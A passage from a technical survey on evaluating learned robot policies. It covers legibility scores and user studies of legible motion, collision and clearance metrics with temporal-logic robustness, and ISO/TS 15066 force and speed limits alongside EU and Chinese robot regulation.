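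P(S to Q | G) ≈ exp(−C[S to Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

The numerator contains the cost of reaching G via the observed path, and the denominator contains the cost of going there directly. If the observed path is hardly a detour, the ratio is close to 1.

To get a probability for each goal, Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by P(G), the probability the observer assigned to the goal beforehand, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across all the goals.

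The legibility score is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal G* over the whole motion, which lasts for a time T:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with for example f(t) = T − t

The weight f(t) falls steadily to zero, so clarity counts most early in a reach, because by the end everyone can see where the hand has gone.

### A reach with two possible goals

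Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) on a table top, with one object at (−0.3, 1) and another at (0.3, 1). The first coordinate is metres to the right and the second is metres forwards. The robot is reaching for the right-hand object. The cost function is ten times the path length, and the observer initially considers both goals equally likely.

The cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels. So does V_G(S), because the objects are equally far from the start. This leaves

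P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_right(Q) − V_left(Q)))

Halfway along the direct path, at (0.15, 0.5), the right-hand object is 0.522 metres away and the left-hand one 0.673. The costs are 5.22 and 6.73, so P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.51)), or about 0.82.

Suppose instead that the hand first goes to (0.3, 0.5) and then straight forwards. At that point the distances are 0.5 and 0.781 metres, and P(right) is about 0.94. The whole path is 1.083 metres long instead of 1.044, or 3.7 per cent longer.

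| Distance forwards (m) | P(right), direct path | P(right), path through (0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the hand moves forwards at a steady rate in both cases, the legibility scores are 0.70 for the direct path and 0.78 for the exaggerated one. Without the early weighting, they would be 0.79 and 0.86. Dragan and Srinivasa's own examples use squared speed as the cost instead of path length, which gives the same straight paths in open space but different probabilities.

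### Why exaggeration needs a limit

Suppose the hand swings a metre out, to (1, 0.5), before turning back to the right-hand object. The path is nearly twice as long as the direct one, yet P(right) at the turning point rises to 0.995.

The formula gives this result because it only compares the goals with each other. Under the model, this swing is about 11,000 times less probable than a direct path if the robot is going for the right-hand object, and over two million times less probable if it is going for the left-hand one. The formula therefore favours the right-hand object by a factor of about 200, even though both goals explain the motion very poorly. A real observer might decide that the robot had broken down or was doing something else, but the model doesn't include those possibilities.

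Dragan and Srinivasa show that with two goals and their squared-speed cost, moving any part of the path further from the wrong goal always raises the legibility score. An optimiser can therefore exaggerate the motion without limit. They prevent this by capping the path's cost at β, so that the motion stays reasonably close to what people expect.

The ceiling was tested with people in the original 2013 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*.

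Each of 297 people recruited online watched one slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt sure which goal it was heading for. Earlier correct answers scored higher, and wrong answers scored zero. Seven groups saw different amounts of exaggeration, and this difference accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in scores. Scores rose with exaggeration until β reached 40, then levelled off.

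Scores did not fall significantly at the highest setting, β = 320, although the researchers had expected them to. With that much exaggeration, most people answered either at once or at the end, so the test provided little information about the middle of the motion. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of the motion. They were more confident and more often correct at β = 40 than with the direct path or the most exaggerated one. People who saw the most exaggerated path were also much more inclined to believe the robot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between β = 40 and β = 320, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies a value below 0.05.

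The value of 40 applies to a dot in one scene. Developers would have to find the right limit for their own robot by testing it with people.

### Cheaper scores

Computing the full score requires the lowest cost of getting from every point on the path to every candidate goal. In open space this is a straight-line distance, but for a seven-jointed arm among obstacles it is hard to compute. Zhou and colleagues use two simpler scores. Their general definition averages the probability of the true goal given the robot's current state, weighting every centimetre of the path equally. For the robot crossing a floor with obstacles, they instead average the cosine of the angle between the robot's heading and the direction to its target. The cosine is 1 when the robot heads straight for the target and 0 when it moves at right angles to that direction.

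Using only the current state loses little in the two-goal example, because the cost of the path so far cancels and the full model also depends only on where the hand is. The weighting is a bigger problem, because clarity near the end counts as much as clarity at the start and, as with any path-weighted score, time spent hesitating at an ambiguous point makes no difference.

The heading score can rank motions in the wrong order. In the example, the direct path scores 1.00 and the exaggerated path 0.96, although the exaggerated path is more legible under the observer model. The heading formula does not include the other goal, so it measures directness, which is closer to predictability. Directness is a reasonable substitute for legibility when the robot has a single known target, as in the floor task, but a poor one when two cups stand side by side.

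A third option keeps the comparison between goals without planning whole paths. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each action separately. It takes the log of the action's probability if the robot's inferred goal is correct, and subtracts the log of its probability under the alternative goal most easily confused with it. These probabilities depend mainly on how much closer the action brings the hand to each goal. At the start of the direct path in the example, the hand approaches the right-hand object faster than the left-hand one, by about 17 centimetres per metre moved. On the exaggerated path the difference is about 30 centimetres per metre, so this score ranks the two paths in the same order as the full model.

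The heading score falls whenever the robot turns away from its target, even when it has to go around an obstacle. When Zhou and colleagues searched for the least legible runs of a hand-designed controller, most of the paths were long detours around obstacles in the middle of the floor. Their learned policy averaged 0.877 on ordinary tasks, equivalent to a steady heading about 29 degrees off target, and 0.784 on tasks a search selected for low legibility. Part of that drop may come from the obstacle layout rather than a fault in the policy.

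Someone who can see an obstacle would expect the robot to go around it. The observer model can account for this if its cost includes obstacles, because a detour that every path to the goal requires does not count against that goal. The detour is still illegible if it also leads towards another goal, or if the observer cannot see what the robot is avoiding. Including obstacles in the cost does not make the optimised motion cautious. In an example by Dragan and Srinivasa, optimising for legibility pushed the path much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because moving to that side made the goal clearer.

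### Scoring a learned policy

An evaluator can compute all of these scores from recorded trajectories, without looking inside the policy. But the evaluator has to supply the candidate goals, the observer's cost and the viewpoint, and each choice can change the result a great deal. The table shows the probability of the right-hand object halfway along the same direct path under different assumptions:

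| Assumption | P(right) at (0.15, 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.82 |
| A third object at (0, 1) | 0.54 |
| Cost of 5 times path length | 0.68 |
| Cost of 20 times path length | 0.95 |
| Observer at the side sees only how far forwards the hand is | 0.50 |

A legibility score of 0.8 therefore means little on its own. Two policies' scores are comparable only if the evaluator uses the same assumptions for both.

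For a tabletop task, the candidate goals might be all the objects the robot could pick up. If a policy picks up the wrong cup, the evaluator also has to decide which cup counts as the true goal. A bystander trying to keep out of the way needs to know where the hand is going, so it makes sense to score the motion against the cup the robot picked up and count the mistake separately.

The cost function is harder to choose because people disagree about what a robot will do. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, would reach for an object with another one beside it, and each person described a different motion. One thought HERB's large hand would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) discusses the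 same problem for sequences of symbolic actions. Persiani and Hellström argue that a planner should compute legibility using the observer's model of the robot, which may differ from the robot's own model of the task.

Viewpoint matters because exaggeration works only if the observer can see it. A sideways swing is obvious to someone facing the robot, but someone at the side of the table may barely notice it. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier planning methods that keep the expressive part of a motion within the observer's field of view.

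Some researchers train robots to move legibly instead of only scoring their legibility afterwards. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues include reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of behaviour, among these methods. Two other methods, published in 2024 and 2025, use diffusion models that can produce motion anywhere between ambiguous and distinct. The experiments with people described below used planned motion or hand-designed controllers, so they are evidence about the value of legible motion but not about how legible learned policies are.

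### When people benefit from knowing the goal early

Legible motion seems to help most when the possible goals lie in similar directions and a person has to act before the robot arrives. In Dragan and Srinivasa's original 2013 experiment, 432 people recruited online watched slowed-down videos but did not work with a robot. The videos showed a dot, the robot HERB or a person reaching for one of two objects close together, either directly or with an exaggerated swing.

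One group of participants stopped the video when they knew the goal. The exaggerated reach scored 6.75 on average and the direct one 5.73 (p = 0.019), where random guessing would score 2.5. Another group already knew the goal and rated how well each reach matched what they had imagined. The direct reach scored 0.8 points higher overall on a seven-point scale (p < 0.001), but not for the robot HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched people's expectations at least as well.

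Both effects were small, with the type of motion accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation. HERB's two reaches also differed little, at least by the model's legibility scores of 0.67 and 0.63.

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues gave people a task that depended on working out the robot's goal. Eighteen participants prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to infer which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with exaggerated motion, direct motion and motion from a standard planner that only avoids collisions.

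When the cups were far away and close together, people identified the correct cup 33 per cent sooner with exaggerated motion than with direct motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were well separated, there was no difference.

The time saved did not clearly carry over to the whole task. Total time was lower for 15 people, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Some participants guessed correctly and then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve of the 18 preferred the exaggerated motion, although their ratings of trust, safety and fluency did not differ significantly between exaggerated and direct motion. The collision-avoiding planner did worst on nearly every measure, but the researchers had chosen its least legible paths, so its results represent a worst case rather than typical performance.

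Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, people tended to rate the exaggerated motion as more predictable than the direct one too, and some even called it direct or efficient. In an online follow-up, 16 people watched the motions without having to infer a goal, and about 70 per cent of their choices favoured the direct motion as closer to what they had expected. People apparently come to see motion as natural when it makes their own job easier, so a questionnaire given after a shared task may fail to separate legibility from predictability.

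Liu and colleagues found larger effects in shared control, where a person steers with a joystick while the robot infers their goal and helps. The person knows the goal but not whether the robot has inferred it correctly. In a simulation with 20 people, two targets were about two degrees apart as seen from the starting position. The program paused halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54 of 100 trials with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, compared with 96 of 100 with moderate legibility and 99 of 100 with strong legibility.

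In a second experiment, 15 people guided a real robot arm towards one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27 per cent (p = 0.004), probably because they could let go once they saw that the robot was going to the right box. The reach took 12 per cent longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). The researchers did not stop the real arm to ask people about its goal, so the reduced effort is only indirect evidence that they understood the goal better.

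In the simulation, people found the strongest legibility setting the most intuitive, but they rated collaboration no higher than with the moderate setting (6.95 and 7.00 out of 10), and some found the strongest setting too assertive. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Clear motion might help people notice the mistake sooner, but by then the robot has also taken more control and may be harder to correct.

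### When an early clue makes no difference

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legible motion helps people catch a robot's mistakes. Sixty people each supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm to correct it. The robot was set to succeed without help in either 25 or 75 per cent of attempts, and its motion was direct, legible or deliberately misleading. Ten people were assigned to each of the six combinations of success rate and motion type.

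The researchers expected people who saw legible motion to step in earlier and to judge better whether the robot would succeed, but found no evidence for either hypothesis. People waited a long time whether or not they could infer the goal. With the less competent robot, people stepped in when only 4.4 per cent of the path remained for legible motion and 4.6 per cent for direct motion. With the more competent robot, the figures were 16.1 and 14.2 per cent.

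The task may explain part of this. In half of the planned failures, the robot was going to miss the holes and put the shape down near the right one. An exaggerated swing can show which of two holes the robot is heading for, but it is unlikely to reveal a near miss to someone who considers only the holes as possible goals. The groups may also have been too small to show a modest effect.

The robot's record affected people's corrections more than its motion did. People missed fewer of the competent robot's mistakes, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and miss more. They failed to correct 2.8 per cent of its planned failures, compared with 11.3 per cent for the less competent robot. They also corrected 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0 per cent for the less competent one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a good robot to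 a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

### Signalling the wrong intention

All of these experiments treated the robot's goal as the thing to make clear. But a pedestrian meeting a robot in a narrow hallway needs to know which side it will pass on, because its destination is obvious and not very useful to them.

Goyal and colleagues compared these two kinds of intention in a hallway two metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth putting up stickers while a wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. Each person encountered the robot under five versions of its controller. One version signalled the robot's destination, and another signalled a passing side chosen at random. An adaptive version chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take. Social Momentum reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from the movements of the person and the robot.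 The last version avoided collisions without signalling anything.

| Controller | Competence rating (1–9) | Time from settled clearance to closest approach (s) | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| Random side | 5.05 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| No signal | 5.05 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

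The time column shows how long before their closest approach the robot and the participant were already on course to pass at least 80 centimetres apart. Signalling the destination gave no benefit over signalling nothing. With this controller, the robot kept to a direct line down the hallway, and participants complained that it ignored where they were. They also changed speed more abruptly than with any of the three controllers that signalled a side.

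The researchers predicted that legible controllers would beat the one with no signal, that signalling a side would beat signalling a destination, and that adapting would beat a fixed choice. The results only partly supported each prediction. For instance, people walked more smoothly with the random-side controller than with no signal, but did not rate it as more competent.

People also gave similar answers for all five controllers when asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going. That may be because everyone already knew which end of the hallway it was heading for. The researchers added the time and share measures in an exploratory analysis after this question showed no differences. Both measures improve when the robot moves out of the way early, even if nobody has worked out where it is going, so some of the benefit may come from the robot giving way. The best evidence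 that the signal itself helps comes from the random-side controller. It often went against the side people normally chose, yet encounters still settled about a second earlier than with no signal.

### Distracted observers

In most legibility experiments, researchers ask people to watch the robot closely. Goyal and colleagues include inattention in their observer model by dividing the cost by a number λ, which is larger for more distracted people. In the reaching example, setting λ to 2 halves the cost from ten to five times path length and lowers the halfway probability from 0.82 to 0.68. As λ grows, the goals become equally likely and the motion conveys nothing about which one the robot is reaching for.

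The researchers hypothesised that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones. To test this, they had another 45 people walk the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. In these trials, the robot used only the two adaptive controllers and the one with no signal. The data did not support the hypothesis.

The distracted group rated all three controllers similarly, so the advantage in perceived competence disappeared, but their walking still differed between controllers. Encounters settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signal. People also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no signal (p < 0.05). A questionnaire alone would have missed these differences. The differences between controllers come from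 the same 45 people, but the attentive group consisted of different people, from the first experiment, and the distracted group walked more slowly than they did.

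## Collision behaviour: distance, speed and force

Legible motion helps people keep out of a robot's way, but a legibility score does not capture how close the robot came to them or how hard it hit them, so evaluators measure collision behaviour separately. The coarsest measure is whether the robot touched anything it should have avoided. Finer measures include the number and duration of contacts, the robot's distance from obstacles, its speed near them, and the force of any impact.

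### What each measure needs

A person watching the robot can record whether it collided. When Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies for flipping and serving a pancake, their evaluators answered a yes-or-no question about collisions after each run. One policy had no collisions in 23 runs but succeeded in only 4 of them. Another collided in 2 of its 17 runs and succeeded in 11.

A yes-or-no record of collisions doesn't distinguish brushing a sleeve from smashing a jug. Counting contacts adds some detail, but the count depends on how the evaluator separates one contact from the next. A gripper that rattles against a bottle for half a second might touch it five times, while one that shoves the bottle steadily across the table touches it once. The shove would rank as worse if the evaluator measured time in contact instead.

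| Measure | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Any contact | An observer or a contact sensor; in simulation, the list of touching objects |
| Number of contacts, time in contact | The same with times, and a rule for merging brief touches |
| Clearance | The position and shape of the robot and of everything near it |
| Speed near obstacles | The same, plus the robot's speed |
| Time to collision | The same, plus the direction of motion and the obstacle's velocity |
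| Force and pressure | A sensor at the point of contact; in simulation, a realistic model of how both surfaces give way |

A simulator already has most of the information needed to measure clearance. On a real robot, clearance is hard to measure because cameras have to locate every obstacle, including people, and the arm often blocks the view. The evaluator also has to measure from the whole arm, because measuring only from the hand would miss an elbow catching on a divider.

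The recording can also skip the closest moment of a near miss. At 20 samples per second, a hand moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 2.5 centimetres between samples.

### Intended contact

Manipulation involves touching things, so a contact sensor alone can't identify collisions. The evaluator also needs a list of permitted contacts, which might allow the gripper to touch the bowl but not the table. The list may have to change during the task. For example, when a robot puts a mug on a plate, the mug should touch the plate only at the end.

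Even a permitted contact can be too hard, as when a robot slams a mug down, so the evaluator also needs a limit on speed or force. Contact with people can also be intentional, as when a robot hands someone a tool, but it still has to be gentle enough.

Simulators usually report which two objects are touching. A force sensor in a robot's wrist measures only the total load on the hand, so the evaluator has to use video or the robot's position to work out what caused that load. The sensor also does not detect contacts further up the arm.

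### Average clearance and the nearest miss

Average clearance is the path-weighted average introduced earlier, (1/L) ∫ d ds, with d as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Zhou and colleagues also average the robot's speed over the path, giving more weight to the parts close to an obstacle:

near-obstacle speed = ∫ (v/d) ds / ∫ (1/d) ds

Here v is the robot's speed. A stretch of path 1 centimetre from an obstacle counts ten times as much as an equally long stretch 10 centimetres away.

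Suppose two runs each consist of three segments 20 centimetres long, with these invented values:

| Segment | Run 1: clearance (m) | Run 1: speed (m/s) | Run 2: clearance (m) | Run 2: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

The measures then come out as follows:

| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
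| Average clearance (m) | 0.093 | 0.153 |
| Smallest clearance (m) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average speed (m/s) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Near-obstacle speed (m/s) | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Run 2 passes within a centimetre of an obstacle at its highest speed, while run 1 slows down for its closest pass. Run 2 still looks safer on averages, because its average clearance is higher and its average speed is lower. An evaluator who reports average clearance should therefore report the smallest clearance too.

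Near-obstacle speed ranks the two runs sensibly, but it does not show how close the robot came to an obstacle. Because the formula averages speed, a robot that moves at a constant 0.4 metres per second scores 0.4 whether it stays a metre from everything or passes very close to a person's face. If the robot touches something, the distance d is zero and the weight becomes infinite. The evaluator then has to set a minimum distance, such as 1 centimetre, and that choice affects the score.

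Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A hand 10 centimetres from someone's arm and approaching it at 0.5 metres per second has a time to collision of 0.2 seconds, which leaves the person hardly any time to react. If the hand moves parallel to the arm, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, however small the gap. The calculation assumes that the robot and the obstacle keep the same speed and direction, so it can badly underestimate the danger from a robot that is about to turn. The evaluator must leave out the object the robot is supposed to grasp, because the time to collision with that object falls to zero in every successful reach.

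### Rules with a margin

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time. A rule can be as simple as "always stay at least 10 centimetres from the nearest person". It can also include conditions and deadlines, as in "if the left arm drops the spatula, the right arm must pick it up within 10 seconds". A program can then check every recorded run against the rule.

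The program gives two results. One is whether the run satisfied the rule. The other is the *robustness value*, a signed number for the margin by which the run satisfied or broke it. For the 10-centimetre rule, the robustness value is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 0.10)

where d(t) is the clearance at time t. This is the smallest margin at any moment of the run. If the two runs above took place near a person, both would break the rule, but run 1 would score −0.02 metres and run 2 −0.09. Search programs can use the same number to look for failures, by choosing test cases that make it as low as possible.

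More complicated rules combine margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "If P then Q" is true when P is false or Q is true, so its margin is the larger of the margin by which P fails and the margin by which Q holds.

The value of an "always" rule depends on the worst moment, so a run that comes within 9 centimetres of someone for a hundredth of a second gets the same value as one that stays that close for ten seconds. If duration matters, the rule has to include it. A single faulty distance reading can also decide the result.

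Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied such a rule to the bowl-pushing task described earlier. They wanted the robot not to touch the table while pushing the bowl. A sensor on the hand gave readings of about 20 without contact and more than 500 with it, and the rule was

always: if contact > 100, then z > 0.25

where z is the height of the hand above the table. The robustness value is therefore the smallest value over the run of

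max(100 − contact, z − 0.25)

If the robot never touches anything, the first term and the score both stay near 80. During contact, the first term falls below −400, so the score depends on the height, which is only a few hundredths above or below the threshold. The scores of all six policies fell into two groups, around 80 and around 0.

A score of 80 here means that the robot missed the bowl, even though it looks far better than a score of 0.03. One policy had most of its scores near 80 and missed the bowl nine times. Another never missed the bowl but broke the height rule most often. The two groups of scores are far apart because one term is in sensor units and the other is a height. Recording the height in millimetres would have greatly changed the gap between them, but not the sign of any score.

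The researchers used this effect on purpose in their energy-bar experiment. They multiplied the change in gripper width by 1,000 so that runs in which a gripper never closed would stand out, with a score of about 9. This scaling makes a plot easier to read, but an average of such scores would mean very little. A developer could instead divide each margin by a meaningful amount, such as the largest acceptable error, or report whether contact occurred and then give height margins only for the runs with contact.

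### Force and pressure limits for the human body

Distance rules are little use when a robot works within reach of people, because some contact is likely. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets limits on this contact. Under its "power and force limiting" mode, a moving robot may touch a person if the force and pressure both stay within the limits for that part of the body.

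DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, reproduces the limits. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the stiffness and effective mass that the specification assigns to each body region. The table combines values for four of the twelve regions:

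| Body region | Pressure limit, clamped (N/cm²) | Force limit, clamped (N) | Force limit, brief impact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | none given | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |

The effective mass of a body part is the mass that resists being pushed away. A hand has little because it recoils easily. For the thigh, the specification uses whole-body mass, since a standing person can't pull the leg away.

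The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults until it became painful. DGUV describes the limits as the third quartile of the results. If that term has its usual meaning, three-quarters of the measured pain thresholds were at or below the limit, so a contact that just meets it would probably be slightly painful for most people. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injury.

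The force and pressure limits both apply, and the robot's shape affects which one a contact reaches first. On the back of the hand, where the lower pressure limit is 190 newtons per square centimetre, a contact area smaller than about 0.7 square centimetres reaches the pressure limit before the force limit. A sharp tool can therefore exceed the pressure limit at a force that a padded one could safely apply. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, suggest that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. This holds only until the force limit becomes the stricter of the two.

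### Clamping and brief impact

The specification sets separate limits for clamping, where a body part is trapped between the robot and something else, such as a table, and for brief impacts in free space, where the body part recoils. For most of the body, the impact limits are twice the clamping limits, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a sustained one. This increase does not apply to the skull or face.

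Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out that ISO/TS 15066 defines these cases inconsistently. In one place the distinction depends only on whether the body part can recoil, and in another it also depends on how long the contact lasts. Suppose a robot presses someone's hand against a table and pulls back after a tenth of a second. The hand could not recoil, but the contact was brief, so an assessor could defend a limit of either 140 or 280 newtons. DGUV's guide sensibly applies the lower limit to the lasting force and the higher one to any short peak.

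### How fast the robot may move

A designer cannot easily control the force of an accidental impact, but can limit the robot's speed beforehand. The specification relates force to speed with a simple model in which the robot is a mass m_R, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

When the robot hits the body part at speed v, the spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass:

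μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pressed with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal at the maximum permitted force F_max and solving for v gives

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

A heavier robot or stiffer tissue lowers the permitted speed. The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it is carrying.

Zanella and colleagues apply this to a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, without a gripper or load. Its effective mass is 5.545 kilograms. For a face that is free to move, the reduced mass is 5.545 × 4.4 / 9.945, or 2.45 kilograms. The stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre, and √(2.45 × 75,000) is about 429, so the permitted speed is 65 / 429, or 0.15 metres per second.

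A clamped face can't recoil, so its effective mass is in practice infinite and the reduced mass equals the robot's own 5.545 kilograms. The permitted speed falls to 0.10 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues get the same two figures for the face. The same calculation for the chest and hand uses the doubled force limit when the body part is free:

| Body part | Free to move (m/s) | Clamped (m/s) |
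|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Hand | 1.39 | 0.22 |

The speed limit is higher for a free hand than for the chest because the hand is light and gets pushed aside. When both are clamped, the limit is lower for the hand because its tissue is stiffer. A policy that moves the robot at 1 metre per second could therefore be within the limit for a hand in open space but at more than four times the limit for a hand resting on a table.

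DGUV's guide requires designers to rule out contact with the head through the layout of the workplace, and to prevent any contact with the eyes and larynx. The values for the face therefore do not make it acceptable for a robot to hit someone in the face at any speed.

Zanella and colleagues give a much higher speed limit for a free hand, about 2 metres per second. By the same formula, an impact at that speed would produce about 400 newtons, well over the 280-newton limit. They apparently derived the hand's force limit from its pressure limit.

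Their criticism of how the specification treats clamping is more convincing. The specification lowers the force limit for a clamped hand to 140 newtons but keeps the hand's effective mass at 0.6 kilograms, as if it could still recoil. That permits a speed of 0.69 metres per second instead of 0.22. If the hand can't move, the model predicts a peak force of nearly 450 newtons at the higher speed.

The model also leaves out the motors, which can keep pressing after the arm has stopped. Half the moving mass is only a rough estimate of the robot's effective mass, which varies with the arm's pose and the direction of impact. Using the mass calculated for each pose, Zanella and colleagues found an average limit of 0.22 metres per second for a free face, compared with 0.15 under the half-mass rule. In some poses, however, the effective mass can be higher than the rule assumes, and then the permitted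 speed is too high. Even the half-mass rule can be hard to apply. Of the four commercial robots Kirschner and colleagues tested, only one had reliable manufacturer data on the masses of its parts.

Assessors therefore measure forces as well as calculating them. DGUV's guide describes a fixed device with a spring that imitates the stiffness of the body part, and calls for at least 1,000 samples per second. In the spring model, the Panda's impact with a free hand lasts about 8 milliseconds, so a policy's ordinary log, with perhaps 20 samples per second, would usually miss it.

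### The 2025 standard and newer limits

ISO revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, an annex to its second part includes the force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. The revision also uses "collaborative" to describe only applications, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, surroundings and task, and no longer the robot itself. An application can therefore be unsafe even if the arm is gentle, for example when the arm holds a knife.

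The standard does not cover most of the places where developers hope to use learned policies. Its first part excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025), and its second part excludes settings open to the public (ISO, 2025). The limits can still serve as a reference for a home robot, but meeting them does not make the robot compliant with the standard. They are also based on tests with adults, and a home may contain children.

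The limits may change. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes later experiments that measured people's tolerance of real impacts, and researchers have submitted the results to the standards committees. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a separate draft report for all kinds of machinery, proposes much stricter limits. It would allow a clamping force of 43 newtons if the same person experiences it at most once a day, and 22 newtons if it happens more often. The existing limit for a clamped hand is 140 newtons, however often it happens. ISO has not published the draft and has sent it back to the committee.

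Accounting for how often contact occurs would matter for learned policies. A robot that bumps a co-worker forty times a shift would be miserable to work with, even if each contact stayed just under the present limit.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet when designing and building machinery before they can sell it. It will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation's introduction mentions machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous.

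The requirements on moving parts now cover both hazardous contact with people and psychological stress, according to a list of changes from CEN, the European standards committee. Control systems have new requirements too, and manufacturers must test safety functions, such as the one that stops the robot when someone comes too close.

An independent body must assess products in six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament's summary, these include safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A network that decides when the robot must stop for a person may well fall into this category. But if a learned policy only picks up cups while a conventional safety controller limits its speed and force, the policy is not a safety component.

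Manufacturers usually show that they meet such a law by following a recognised standard, but there isn't one yet for humanoid robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a trade guide that reviewed five ISO standards being prepared for humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published by September 2026. The most relevant to factories, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that have to balance actively. Cutting the power to these robots can make them fall on someone, a problem that fixed arms don't have. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was close to approval. Even the European edition of the 2025 industrial robot standard refers to the old directive, according to an annex in ISO (2025).

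China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They advise a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. They also set performance minimums, including success rates of 90 per cent for grasping rigid objects with one arm and 85 per cent for soft or fragile ones.

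The speed limit is easy to check, but meeting it does not guarantee a harmless collision. If a 60-kilogram humanoid walked into someone's chest at 0.5 metres per second, the ISO formula would give a peak force of about 330 newtons counting half the robot's mass, or about 390 counting all of it. The limit is 280 newtons. This estimate is rough because the formula was designed for robot arms and a humanoid's joints may give way on impact. It suggests that a heavy humanoid would need to avoid people or yield on contact, as well as slow down.

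### Testing the machine or testing the policy

The ISO limits and the European law mainly concern the machine and its safety functions. A US report on force tests, listed in the standards database StandICT.eu, treats the robot as one component of an application and warns against considering it safe "out of the box".

Under DGUV's guide, an assessor may take limits on speed or force into account only if they are part of a certified safety function. Otherwise, the assessor must switch them off for the test or assume the worst case. Even if a policy has learned to move slowly near people, the assessor therefore tests at the highest speed the safety controller would allow.

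This makes sense for a learned policy, because nobody can guarantee it will stay slow in a new situation. But it can make the robot less useful. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most force-limiting methods slow the robot even when nobody is near, because they assume contact is always possible. Some researchers instead monitor the distance to people and apply the force limits only at close range.

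The existing procedure also fits conventional robots better than those running learned policies. DGUV's guide allows assessors to measure only a few selected contacts if the designer has planned the robot's paths well. A learned policy has no fixed paths, so the robot could hit someone with any part of the arm, in many poses. The guide also calls for new measurements after a program change, which would presumably include retraining a policy.

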